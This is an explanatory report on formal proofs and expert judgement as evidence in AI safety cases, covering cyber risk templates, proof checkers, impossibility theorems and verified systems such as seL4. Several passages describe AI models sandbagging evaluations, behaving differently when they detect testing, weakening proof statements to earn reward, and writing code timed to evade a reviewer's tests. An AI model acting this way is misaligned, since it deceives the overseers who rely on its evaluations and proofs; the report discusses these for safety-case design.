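# Formal Proofs and Expert Judgement as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

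## Safety cases and the two kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start a reactor or release an AI model. An independent reviewer then looks for faults in it, and a board or a regulator decides. The burden of proof is on the writer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. Test results alone do not meet that standard, however many there are, because the writer must also argue why they are enough.

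A safety case can use many kinds of evidence, from crash tests to maintenance logs. Mathematical proof and expert judgement are near opposite ends of this range. A proof checked step by step by a computer has no gaps in what it covers, but it covers only what someone has managed to express mathematically. Experts can judge almost anything, including how criminals will behave next year, but they can be badly wrong.

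### Where the practice comes from

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the requirement for them to a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, and the new licensing scheme required operators to produce a safety case.

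Elsewhere regulators mostly wrote specific rules. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, cites a 1965 British rule that nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Rules like that suit a familiar machine much better than a one-off oil platform, and a company can obey all of them without asking what might go wrong at its own site. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 men, and after a public inquiry the offshore industry had to write safety cases too. The railways followed in 1994. Fatal accidents at King's Cross and Clapham had already changed how they assessed risk, and privatisation was breaking up British Rail into separate companies that shared tracks and hazards.

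Aviation uses safety cases for some approvals but not others. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic in Europe, treats a safety case as a means of getting regulatory approval for a service. Aircraft certification doesn't require one, yet aircraft have an extremely low accident rate, which is awkward for advocates of safety cases. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation by safety case works better than regulation without it. Industries adopted safety cases because stating their reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it unstated. Some safety cases have also failed badly. After an accident to a British Nimrod military aircraft, the official reviewer criticised both the construction and the assessment of its safety case.

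AI developers and governments became interested in safety cases around 2024. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), explained its interest in August of that year. Tests of ability were enough to rule out certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause them, but much more capable models might need other arguments and evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues add that a safety case lets developers choose the methods that fit a particular system, which matters when the technology changes faster than rules can be written. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included the idea in their safety policies by then. In February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that full and correct safety cases for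 the most advanced systems were still out of reach.

Some specialists in the older industries think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases justify a finished model at release. Engineers in aerospace or nuclear power develop the argument from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service.

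### One argument taken apart

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a new model gives attackers no significant help with cyberattacks. It uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Claims are statements about the world, evidence directly supports the lowest-level claims, and arguments connect each level to the next.

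The top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split it into a claim about conventional attacks and a claim about novel ones. For conventional attacks, they write down risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person without technical training uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity would. Developers cannot test this on a real power grid, so the paper substitutes capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles in which the solver must recover a hidden string. The lowest-level claim is then that the model scored below the apprentice's level in a stated test set-up, which a record of the test results can support directly.

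Each step down needs a side-claim, which is a reason why the lower claims are enough to support the one above. The step from real attacks to puzzles needs the side-claim that the puzzles and the pass mark are adequate stand-ins. The step from the model's ability to its score needs the side-claim that the testers drew out everything the model could do. According to Goemans and colleagues, the second side-claim could be false because the testers put too little work into prompts, tools and extra training, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

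A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, its evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might pick puzzles that the model happens to be bad at. A government might know of attack methods that it keeps secret, leaving the list of risk models incomplete without anyone at the company knowing. Including such doubts in the argument gives reviewers specific points to challenge and helps the developer see what needs fixing.

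Goemans and colleagues treat novel attacks in less depth. Their evidence consists of plans to monitor for new kinds of attack, to revise the safety case when one appears, and to take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues complain that this evidence is attached directly to a broad claim, with no argument in between. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) had already shown how this gap might be filled. In its hypothetical version, the developer claims to need at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline. That claim rests on three narrower claims about the activities involved and a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. A successful drill supports the part about the emergency shutdown, while evidence that staff under pressure would not follow the protocol serves as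 a defeater.

### Which claims a proof could carry

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical description of a system meets its specification in every case the description covers. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, for instance that a server never sends out an answer before a filter has cleared it. A proof checker, such as the core of the programs Lean or Rocq, checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the description matches the machine that actually runs, the proof covers every request the server could receive, which even a million test requests could not do.

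Structured expert elicitation means collecting experts' numerical estimates and reasons through a fixed procedure designed to reduce bias and record uncertainty. In the cyber example, an organiser might ask a dozen security professionals for a low figure, a best guess and a high figure for the share of the puzzles a person without training could solve using only internet search. Under the Delphi method, the experts answer in rounds, see anonymous summaries of the others' answers, and may revise their own. Because the estimates are recorded as numbers, others can later check the experts' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

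The claims in the cyber example call for different things:

| Claim | What could support it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and novel attacks together make up all attacks | Logic alone | "Novel" simply means "not conventional" |
| The model scored below the apprentice's level | Tests | It is a fact about how a trained model behaved on set tasks |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Tests, then judgement | Extra training can expose hidden ability, but someone must decide when to stop looking |
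| The puzzles are a good guide to real attacks | Experiments with people, or judgement | Volunteers in a study may lack a real attacker's motives and constraints |
| The developer has picked the risk models that matter | Judgement | No experiment shows that a list of dangers is complete |
| Once staff trigger the shutdown, the software stops serving the model | Proof, with tests of hardware | The claim concerns ordinary code with a definite job |

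Goemans and colleagues name mathematical proof as an acceptable form of evidence, but they propose no machine-checked proof in their template. The one claim they treat as true by logic gives no information about the AI model. The shutdown row goes beyond what they wrote, and it shows that proofs are easiest to use for the conventional software around a model. A proof could also confirm that Barrett and colleagues' seven-day limit follows from the durations of the three activities, but that is simple addition, and the doubt is about whether people would act on time.

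To prove the top claim itself, someone would first have to define "significant help to a person without training" in mathematical terms. The definition would have to cover the person, what they already know, and the defences of whatever they attack.

This argument depends far more on judgement than the word "evaluation" suggests, starting with the choice of what to worry about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) beginning with the most severe outcomes and looking at precedents such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread widely. Someone still has to decide which precedents resemble an attack with AI. Goemans and colleagues ask for expert input on the risk models, the puzzles and the test set-ups, but don't prescribe a procedure for collecting it. They also assume three side-claims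 without evidence. One, that every attack is conventional or novel, is true by logic and needs none. Another, that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model, is also an expert judgement, but nobody has recorded who made it or how sure they were.

### Soundness, relevance and remaining doubt

A reviewer can ask three questions about a piece of evidence: whether it is sound, whether it bears on the claim, and how much doubt remains. People often confuse these questions. For example, the result of a puzzle-based test is unsound if a bug in the scoring program marked solved puzzles as failures. If the scoring was correct but the puzzles resemble nothing an attacker would meet in a power station, the result is sound but irrelevant to a claim about attacks on power stations.

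Barrett and colleagues classify defeaters in a similar way. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, for example its quality. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if sound, supports the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that amateurs have already used the model to break into a utility.

Formal proofs and expert judgement tend to have opposite weaknesses. Once a proof checker has accepted a proof, there is little left to dispute in the proof itself, but it is hard to show that the theorem addresses the danger people care about. An organiser can easily make expert judgement relevant by asking experts about the exact claim, but establishing whether their answers are reliable is much harder.

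Evidence can also be more or less relevant. Barrett and colleagues follow the Assurance 2.0 method and weigh evidence by how much it changes belief in a claim. If reviewers were 95% sure that a model was harmless before a test and 96% sure after it, the test added little evidence, even though their final confidence was high.

Even good evidence leaves some doubt, and a decision-maker has to judge whether it is small enough, though it is disputed whether anyone can reliably quantify it. The amount of doubt can also change while the quality of the testing stays the same. In its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a plain-language companion to the cyber template, AISI warns that confidence should fall as a model's scores approach the danger threshold. A somewhat misplaced pass mark or a slightly unrepresentative puzzle could reverse the conclusion when scores are close to the threshold,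 but hardly matters when they are far below it.

### What published safety cases rest on

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count of the evidence in use, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They searched four digital libraries and followed up references, collecting 112 studies up to August 2025, and recorded which types of evidence each study used. Tests and other observations of behaviour appear explicitly in 42 studies, expert-derived evidence in 18 and formal methods in 14. One study can fall under several types.

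So about one study in eight uses anything like a proof, and even that figure overstates the role of proofs in arguments about the most advanced models. The 14 studies include work on automated driving and railways, where engineers have long written specifications. Lee and colleagues also count techniques such as static analysis, the automatic inspection of program code, as formal methods. Their review covers three published safety case sketches for advanced language models: one on controlling a model that may be untrustworthy, one on safeguards against misuse, and one on training models through debate. It lists none of the three under formal methods, but it lists the first two under expert-derived evidence.

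The figure for experts is also inflated, because the category includes scenario exercises and horizon-scanning as well as formal elicitation such as Delphi studies. The review also excluded grey literature, so most reports that companies publish about their own models will be missing. The ranking probably still holds. Lee and colleagues describe the typical AI safety case as a conditional claim that rests on empirical evidence, and add that many authors do not state how independent, complete or reproducible that evidence is.

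Researchers disagree about whether proofs could do more. In its August 2024 statement, AISI listed "Is stronger verification practical?" among the questions on which opinion was widely split. Advocates of methods that use formal proofs, or mathematical guarantees that hold in the limit, argue that only such methods can make AI safe enough. AISI observed that most developers of the leading models did not use these methods, and that it was unclear whether they could scale to those models. It took neither side, and planned to add collaborations on "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees.

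## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what it assumes

In an AI safety case, a proof checker can confirm that the steps of a proof are valid, but not that the definitions describe the actual machine or that the theorem is the one its users needed.

### From a running system to a checked proof

The server in the earlier example must not send out a language model's answer before a filter has cleared it. Logic does not apply to hardware directly, so an engineer writes a mathematical model of the server, consisting of a set of possible states and a rule for which state can follow which. Each state records which answers have been written, which the filter has cleared and which have left the machine. The specification is a statement about this model: in every state the server can reach, the filter has cleared every answer that has left the machine.

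To prove this, the engineer first notes that nothing has left when the server starts, so the statement is true then. The engineer then shows that no step the server can take changes the statement from true to false. By induction, the statement holds after any number of steps, whatever requests arrive. The engineer or an AI system writes this argument in a formal language, such as Lean, for the proof checker. Checking a proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding it took a lot, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it.

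The theorem and its proof apply only to the engineer's model of the server. Suppose the real server also copies each answer into an error log that customers can read, and the engineer left the log out of the model. The theorem is still true and the checker correctly accepts its proof, but uncleared answers reach customers through the log.

### A sorting routine

A sorting routine is small enough to show the whole process. Insertion sort takes the first item off a list, sorts the rest, and puts the item back where it belongs:

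```
sort(empty list)        = empty list
sort(h, then t)         = insert(h, sort(t))

insert(x, empty list)   = x
insert(x, (h, then t))  = x, then h, then t      if x ≤ h
                        = h, then insert(x, t)   otherwise
```

The obvious specification for a sorting program is that its output is in order, meaning that no item is greater than the next one. Insertion sort meets this specification, but so does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

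The specification therefore needs a second clause requiring every number to occur in the output exactly as many times as in the input. Requiring only that the output contain "the same items" as the input would be ambiguous. If that meant only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and pass.

The proof that insertion sort meets both clauses first shows that inserting x into an ordered list with `insert` gives an ordered list containing the old items plus one x. For an empty list this is immediate. If x is no greater than the first item h, x goes to the front and the order holds. Otherwise h stays in front and x goes somewhere into the tail t. Because t is shorter, we can assume by induction that inserting x into it gives an ordered list. That list begins with either x or the old first item of t, neither of which is less than h,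 so the whole list is in order. It contains the right items because `insert` never drops or copies any. A second induction extends the result to `sort`. If `sort` correctly sorts the tail, inserting the first item into the sorted tail correctly sorts the whole list.

Those few lines cover every finite list of whole numbers, but not speed, since neither clause is about time. They also assume that numbers can be any size and that memory is unlimited.

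Sorting is also unusually easy to specify. Only one list is in order and has the right items, so a wrong program cannot meet both requirements. Specifications in safety cases are mostly prohibitions, and a program that does nothing satisfies most of them, just as a server that never responds satisfies the filter specification.

### Preconditions that no input can meet

Many theorems about programs carry a precondition, which limits the inputs they cover. Binary search, which finds a number in a list by repeatedly halving the part left to search, works only if the list is in increasing order. Suppose an engineer writes this precondition as "for all positions i and j, the item at i is less than the item at j" and forgets to add "whenever i comes before j". When i and j are the same position, the condition requires an item to be less than itself, so no non-empty list meets it. The engineer can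 now prove that the routine finds the right position in every non-empty list that meets the condition, but could also prove that it returns 17 for every such list. Logicians call both theorems vacuously true, because there are no such lists to serve as counterexamples.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. An AI system had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) Its translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

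A reviewer can catch both slips by asking for a witness, a concrete input with a proof that it meets the precondition. If a specification is merely too weak, the reviewer can write deliberately wrong programs, such as the one that returns an empty list, and check whether the specification rules them out. These checks matter more now that AI systems write specifications too. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification firm, point out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved. They cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

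### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the real system but that the proof does not itself establish. Each part needs its own kind of check:

| Part | What could be wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A bug lets a false step through | Run several independently written checkers on the same proof |
| Axioms | An extra axiom assumes what needed proving | List every axiom behind the final theorem |
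| Specification | The theorem is true but is not what people wanted | Have others read it; demand witnesses; try wrong programs; derive known consequences |
| Model of the machine | The real processor, compiler or operating system behaves differently | Test the model against the hardware; verify the compiled program instead of the source code |
| Match between model and deployed system | The translation lost something, or someone changed the code afterwards | Translate mechanically; run both on the same inputs; confirm that the deployed file is the verified one |

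Checking the axioms is the easiest of these, because a single command lists the axioms behind any theorem. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, rests on three. Roughly, they let a mathematician treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an item from any non-empty collection, and merge items that stand in a given relation. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns of two shortcuts. The word "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without a proof, so anything that depends on that step is not fully proved. A tactic called native_decide uses the compiler for part of the checking, which adds a lot of code that must be trusted.

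A file can avoid these shortcuts and still prove nothing of interest. In *MENTA v6*, a post on a Lean forum, González (2025) announced a formal equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Another member then quoted a comment in the file that marked the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, as a stub.

In a safety case, a reviewer can attach defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt, to each row of the table. A bug in the checker would undermine the proof as evidence. A difference between the model and the real server would undercut the step from the proof to the claim, even if the proof were correct.

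### Seventeen million lines that nobody can read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Yet a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

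They could do so because belief in the proof rests on a much smaller program, Lean's kernel, which checks the inferences and is short enough for a careful programmer to read, or even rewrite from scratch. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* puts the core of one independent version, written in Rust, at just over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports.

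Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, and an AI system that writes millions of lines might trigger one by accident or exploit it. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another written separately in a different language, so the communities ran several. The Rust checker nanoda accepted the proof in under 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Mint reports that con-leche and a further checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked from an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the Lean files could not interfere. Dozens of people also rebuilt the library and got the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L.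 Alpögeho*.

Separate checkers still rely on the same rules of logic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the rules must be taken partly on trust. That trust is based on mathematicians having used comparable rules for about a century without finding a contradiction.

The communities checked the axioms and the specification separately. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two comparison tools showed that the statement was identical to Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier,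 so nobody could have shaped the specification to fit this proof. Sutherland also tested the statement by using it to derive others known to be equivalent.

Anthropic describes the same checks of the axioms and the theorem statement for its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Human refereeing is not a higher standard. When Andrew Wiles presented the first serious proof of the theorem in 1993, several mathematicians worked on it for two months before one of them asked the question that exposed a critical gap.

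### How much of that trust carries over to software

The Lean website's claim that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" in mathematics and in software and hardware verification is too strong for software. The Riemann proof depended only on the first three rows of the table above. The zeta function is fully determined by its definition, so there is no machine whose behaviour could differ from the model. The proof's specification was also short, and mathematicians had studied it for 167 years. A software proof depends on all five rows, and its specification was often written recently for one program.

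The formal model can easily differ from the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe SysMoBench, a benchmark whose developers asked Claude to write a formal description of how the program Etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Formal descriptions written by leading AI models scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for conformance to the real code.

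Mechanical translation avoids this kind of invention. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) use fixed extraction tools to turn cryptographic code written in Rust into Lean. AI provers then complete the proofs and the Lean kernel checks them, so they argue that AI output cannot compromise soundness. They are right about the proofs, but the extraction tools become part of the trusted base. A method that takes less work is to run the original program and an executable version of the model on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some mismatches but cannot show that there are none, so applying the proof to the original program still relies on testing.

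Engineers can also prove properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, likes this approach because it removes the compiler and the source language from the trusted base, although the behaviour of the processor and of Linux remains in it. Keles also wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". This should be easy for writers of safety cases, who already have to state the claim.

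### Rice's theorem

The limits described so far come from what people put into a proof. Some researchers go further and argue that proofs of safety for capable AI systems are impossible in principle. Much of this work starts from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953.

Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour concerns what a program does, such as returning an ordered list for every input. Being under 100 lines long is not such a property, because it concerns how the program is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

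The proof shows that any such algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program M and input w, whether M ever stops when run on w. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose an algorithm D could decide whether programs have a property P. We can assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks P, because otherwise the same argument works with the opposite property. Let Q be a program that has P. For any M and w, we can build a new program that first runs M on w and then, if M stops, runs Q on its own input. If M stops on w, the new program behaves like Q and has P. If M never stops, the new program runs forever on every input and lacks P. D's answer about the new program would therefore settle whether M stops on w, so D cannot exist.

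The argument assumes that D handles every program, always answers, and is never wrong, so it does not rule out a method that sometimes answers "don't know".

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to the rules that companies set for AI agents. Its example is whether an agent stays within its refund limit. No analysis can settle this for arbitrary programs, but the company can enforce the limit without analysing the agent. A few lines of code in the payment system can refuse any refund above the limit.

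### Finite rulebooks

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) adapts these ideas to a setting close to current practice. An AI system writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code which of them may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but for each approval it needs a certificate, meaning a finite piece of evidence, which a procedure can check in finite time. The programs can use unlimited time and memory.

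When a program breaks a rule against ever performing a certain action, the number of steps after which the action occurs is a certificate of the violation. Pérez-Acle proves that no system of certificates covers all the programs that obey this rule and only those. Another rule requires a program to eventually answer every request, and a third requires that its published output not depend on a secret. For each of these two rules, no system of certificates covers exactly the compliant programs, and none covers exactly the violating ones.

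A sound gatekeeper cannot certify every safe program. For example, it cannot certify a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the gatekeeper could certify this program, the search would succeed and the program would perform the action, so the gatekeeper would have approved something unsafe. A sound gatekeeper therefore never certifies it, the search never ends, and the program is harmless. Such a program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking code.

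The gatekeeper rejects a harmless program but approves nothing dangerous. This distinction matters for a safety case because the theorem shows that a sound gatekeeper must reject some useful programs, but gives no reason to doubt the certificates it issues.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program for the whole period. Pérez-Acle shows that there is no general shortcut, because a program that computes the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and does the opposite defeats any gatekeeper that answers well before time is up. Real computers have finite memory, so exhaustive checking is possible in principle, but a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, so it soon becomes impractical.

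Ordinary programs rarely cause this trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and running each for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones, which made up 1.6% of the total. Random programs are not designed to hide violations, but an AI system trying to get harmful code past a reviewer could write a program that delays its violation until after any fixed-length test ends.

### Complexity and compliance

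*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) draws a bolder conclusion. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly need a program nearly as long as the digits themselves. Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x, containing the input, the output and the policy that the output should obey. The paper assumes that there are enough compliant interactions for some to be highly complex, and that the verifier is a sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list.

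Hasan's theorem is that for every large enough n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n". Suppose it could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search the system's proofs for a statement of this form for a given n, and print the x that appears in it. The program has to contain n, which takes about log n digits to write, but the rest of it has a fixed length. So for large n, x would have a description far shorter than n, which contradicts the claim that its complexity is greater than n.

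The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used essentially this argument in the 1970s to show that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string is much more complex than the system itself. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) cites several critics of Chaitin's further suggestion that the complexity of a theory measures its power.

Hasan infers from the theorem that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This does not follow, because the theorem rules out proving compliance and high complexity together, and the obstacle is the claim about complexity. Let x consist of a random list of a million numbers, its sorted version and the sorting specification. Its complexity is very high, but a program can easily check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the original list, and the record of that calculation is a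 proof of compliance. The same is true of any policy that a program can check case by case. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which makes sense only if such proofs exist.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines several classical results. Rice's theorem rules out a universal test for programs with unlimited resources, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out a formal system in which every true safety claim has a proof. One could in principle search all the states of any single finite computer, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure.

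The new part of the paper concerns AI systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule that assigns a successor to each program. The paper assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the program's behaviour, not its text. It also assumes that a program that never gives output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

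Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the program itself is known to be safe, and that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates of safety. The paper's own example contradicts the first conclusion. In that example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and each modification removes every output except the one for input 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm can decide the question correctly by always printing "unsafe".

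The second half moves from "no algorithm works for every self-modifying system" to "no self-modifying system can have a certificate". Suppose a chess program keeps improving its own play, but installs a new version only after a fixed, separate checker has accepted a proof that the version makes only legal moves. Its play can keep changing for ever, but if the first version plays legally, so does every later one, by the same kind of induction as for the server. The theorem does not apply, because no legal version ever has an illegal successor. The arrangement does restrict the program, which must not be able to alter the checker and will sometimes have to pass over a better version for lack of a proof.

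Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes must look at a limited sample of behaviour, and so can miss a violation outside that sample. This is true of testers, but a proof can work from the code instead, which is how the one-paragraph proof about insertion sort covers infinitely many lists. Gumbau Mezquita does accept that one fixed finite system can be decidable, and that restricting the permitted modifications can take a system outside the theorem's scope.

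*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a separate theorem about behavioural testing. It assumes that evaluators see a finite set of interactions, that an AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and that two possible models behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can tell the two models apart. The last assumption contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility.

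The paper also gives a more useful bound. Let I be the information, in nats, that a model's inputs carry about whether it is under test. The probability of any given response can then differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, that is at most 10 percentage points. Evaluators can therefore lower the bound by making their tests harder to recognise. These results don't limit proofs about code, and if anything they are a reason to want such proofs.

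### Systems built to be provable

The standard reply to impossibility theorems is that they rule out a single method for deciding every program, but not proofs about particular systems that engineers have built to be provable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They used Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and concluded that alignment should come from the architecture, together with a guarantee that the system always halts. Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite, halting machines are decidable only one at a time. That is enough for a safety case, because a safety case concerns one system in one setting.

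In Pérez-Acle's precise version of the reply, a gatekeeper does its job if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It may allow or reject any other program. The verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of an operating system, for example, admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with its own proof, so its author has to write code that can be proved safe. Safety cases likewise place the burden of proof on the developer.

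The reply is correct, but it doesn't cover systems that nobody designed for proof. The main example is a trained neural network, because training selects for performance and not for a structure that would make an induction easy. Engineers can still prove things about the software around the network. The theorem about the filter holds whatever the language model writes, because the proof covers every possible output. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, since nobody has to predict what the model will do. But the theorem about the filter shows only that no answer is released until the filter clears it. Whether the filter recognises a dangerous answer depends on what the answer means and what a reader could do with it, and nobody has a specification for that.

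## How formally verified software has held up

The software around a neural network is ordinary software, which engineers have been verifying long enough to have a track record. Some verified systems have withstood skilled attackers, but testers have found serious bugs in others that their designers had proved correct.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls which program can use which memory, so one bug in it can let an attacker take over the whole machine. The seL4 kernel, at about 8,700 lines of C, is small enough to verify. Its developers, at the Australian research centre NICTA, announced a proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009).

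They used a method called refinement to prove that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. They showed that if a state c of the running program corresponds to a state a of the specification, and the program can move from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some state a′ that corresponds to c′. The program and the specification start in corresponding states, so by induction every state the program reaches corresponds to one the specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or overflows a buffer, whatever the programs running on it do.

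*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for every line of C. The team found more than 140 bugs in the C code during the verification.

In their 2009 proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware were correct. They also excluded devices that write to memory without going through the processor. Over the next four years, the group proved that the specification keeps programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission. They also checked that the compiled program for ARM processors matched the C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

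The proof still did not cover timing, because the specification does not mention it. A program can sometimes work out another program's secrets by measuring how long its own operations take. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors read memory that the processor was supposed to keep from them. seL4's developers had to add a defence to their version for those processors. The proof contained no mistake, but the processor did not behave as everyone had assumed.

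### DARPA's helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best-known test of seL4. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* reports that a DARPA team loaded special software into a helicopter's flight control computer and invited expert hackers to break in. The hackers had direct, privileged access, which almost always lets experienced attackers succeed, but they never gained unauthorised control despite repeated attempts.

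In a trial under the HACMS programme, attackers tried to reach the flight controls of an uncrewed version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. Some of the software on board was unverified, including an ordinary copy of Linux that handled the camera. Linux ran in a partition that seL4 kept separate from the rest of the system. The attackers started with full control of that partition, and had the source code and six weeks. They could crash the partition but could not break out of it.

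This is a useful precedent for AI because the engineers made no assumptions about what the attackers would do inside the partition. A developer who runs an untrusted AI agent in a sandbox is in much the same position, and needs the sandbox to contain the agent whatever it tries.

In the trial, one team failed for six weeks, which is weak evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could do in two years. The kernel also enforces only the access rights that engineers give it. If the engineers had accidentally given the camera partition access to the flight controller's memory, the hackers could have taken control of the helicopter even though every theorem about seL4 would still have been true.

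### Bugs in a verified compiler

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions that a processor can run. It comes with a proof in Rocq that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying software on a large scale.

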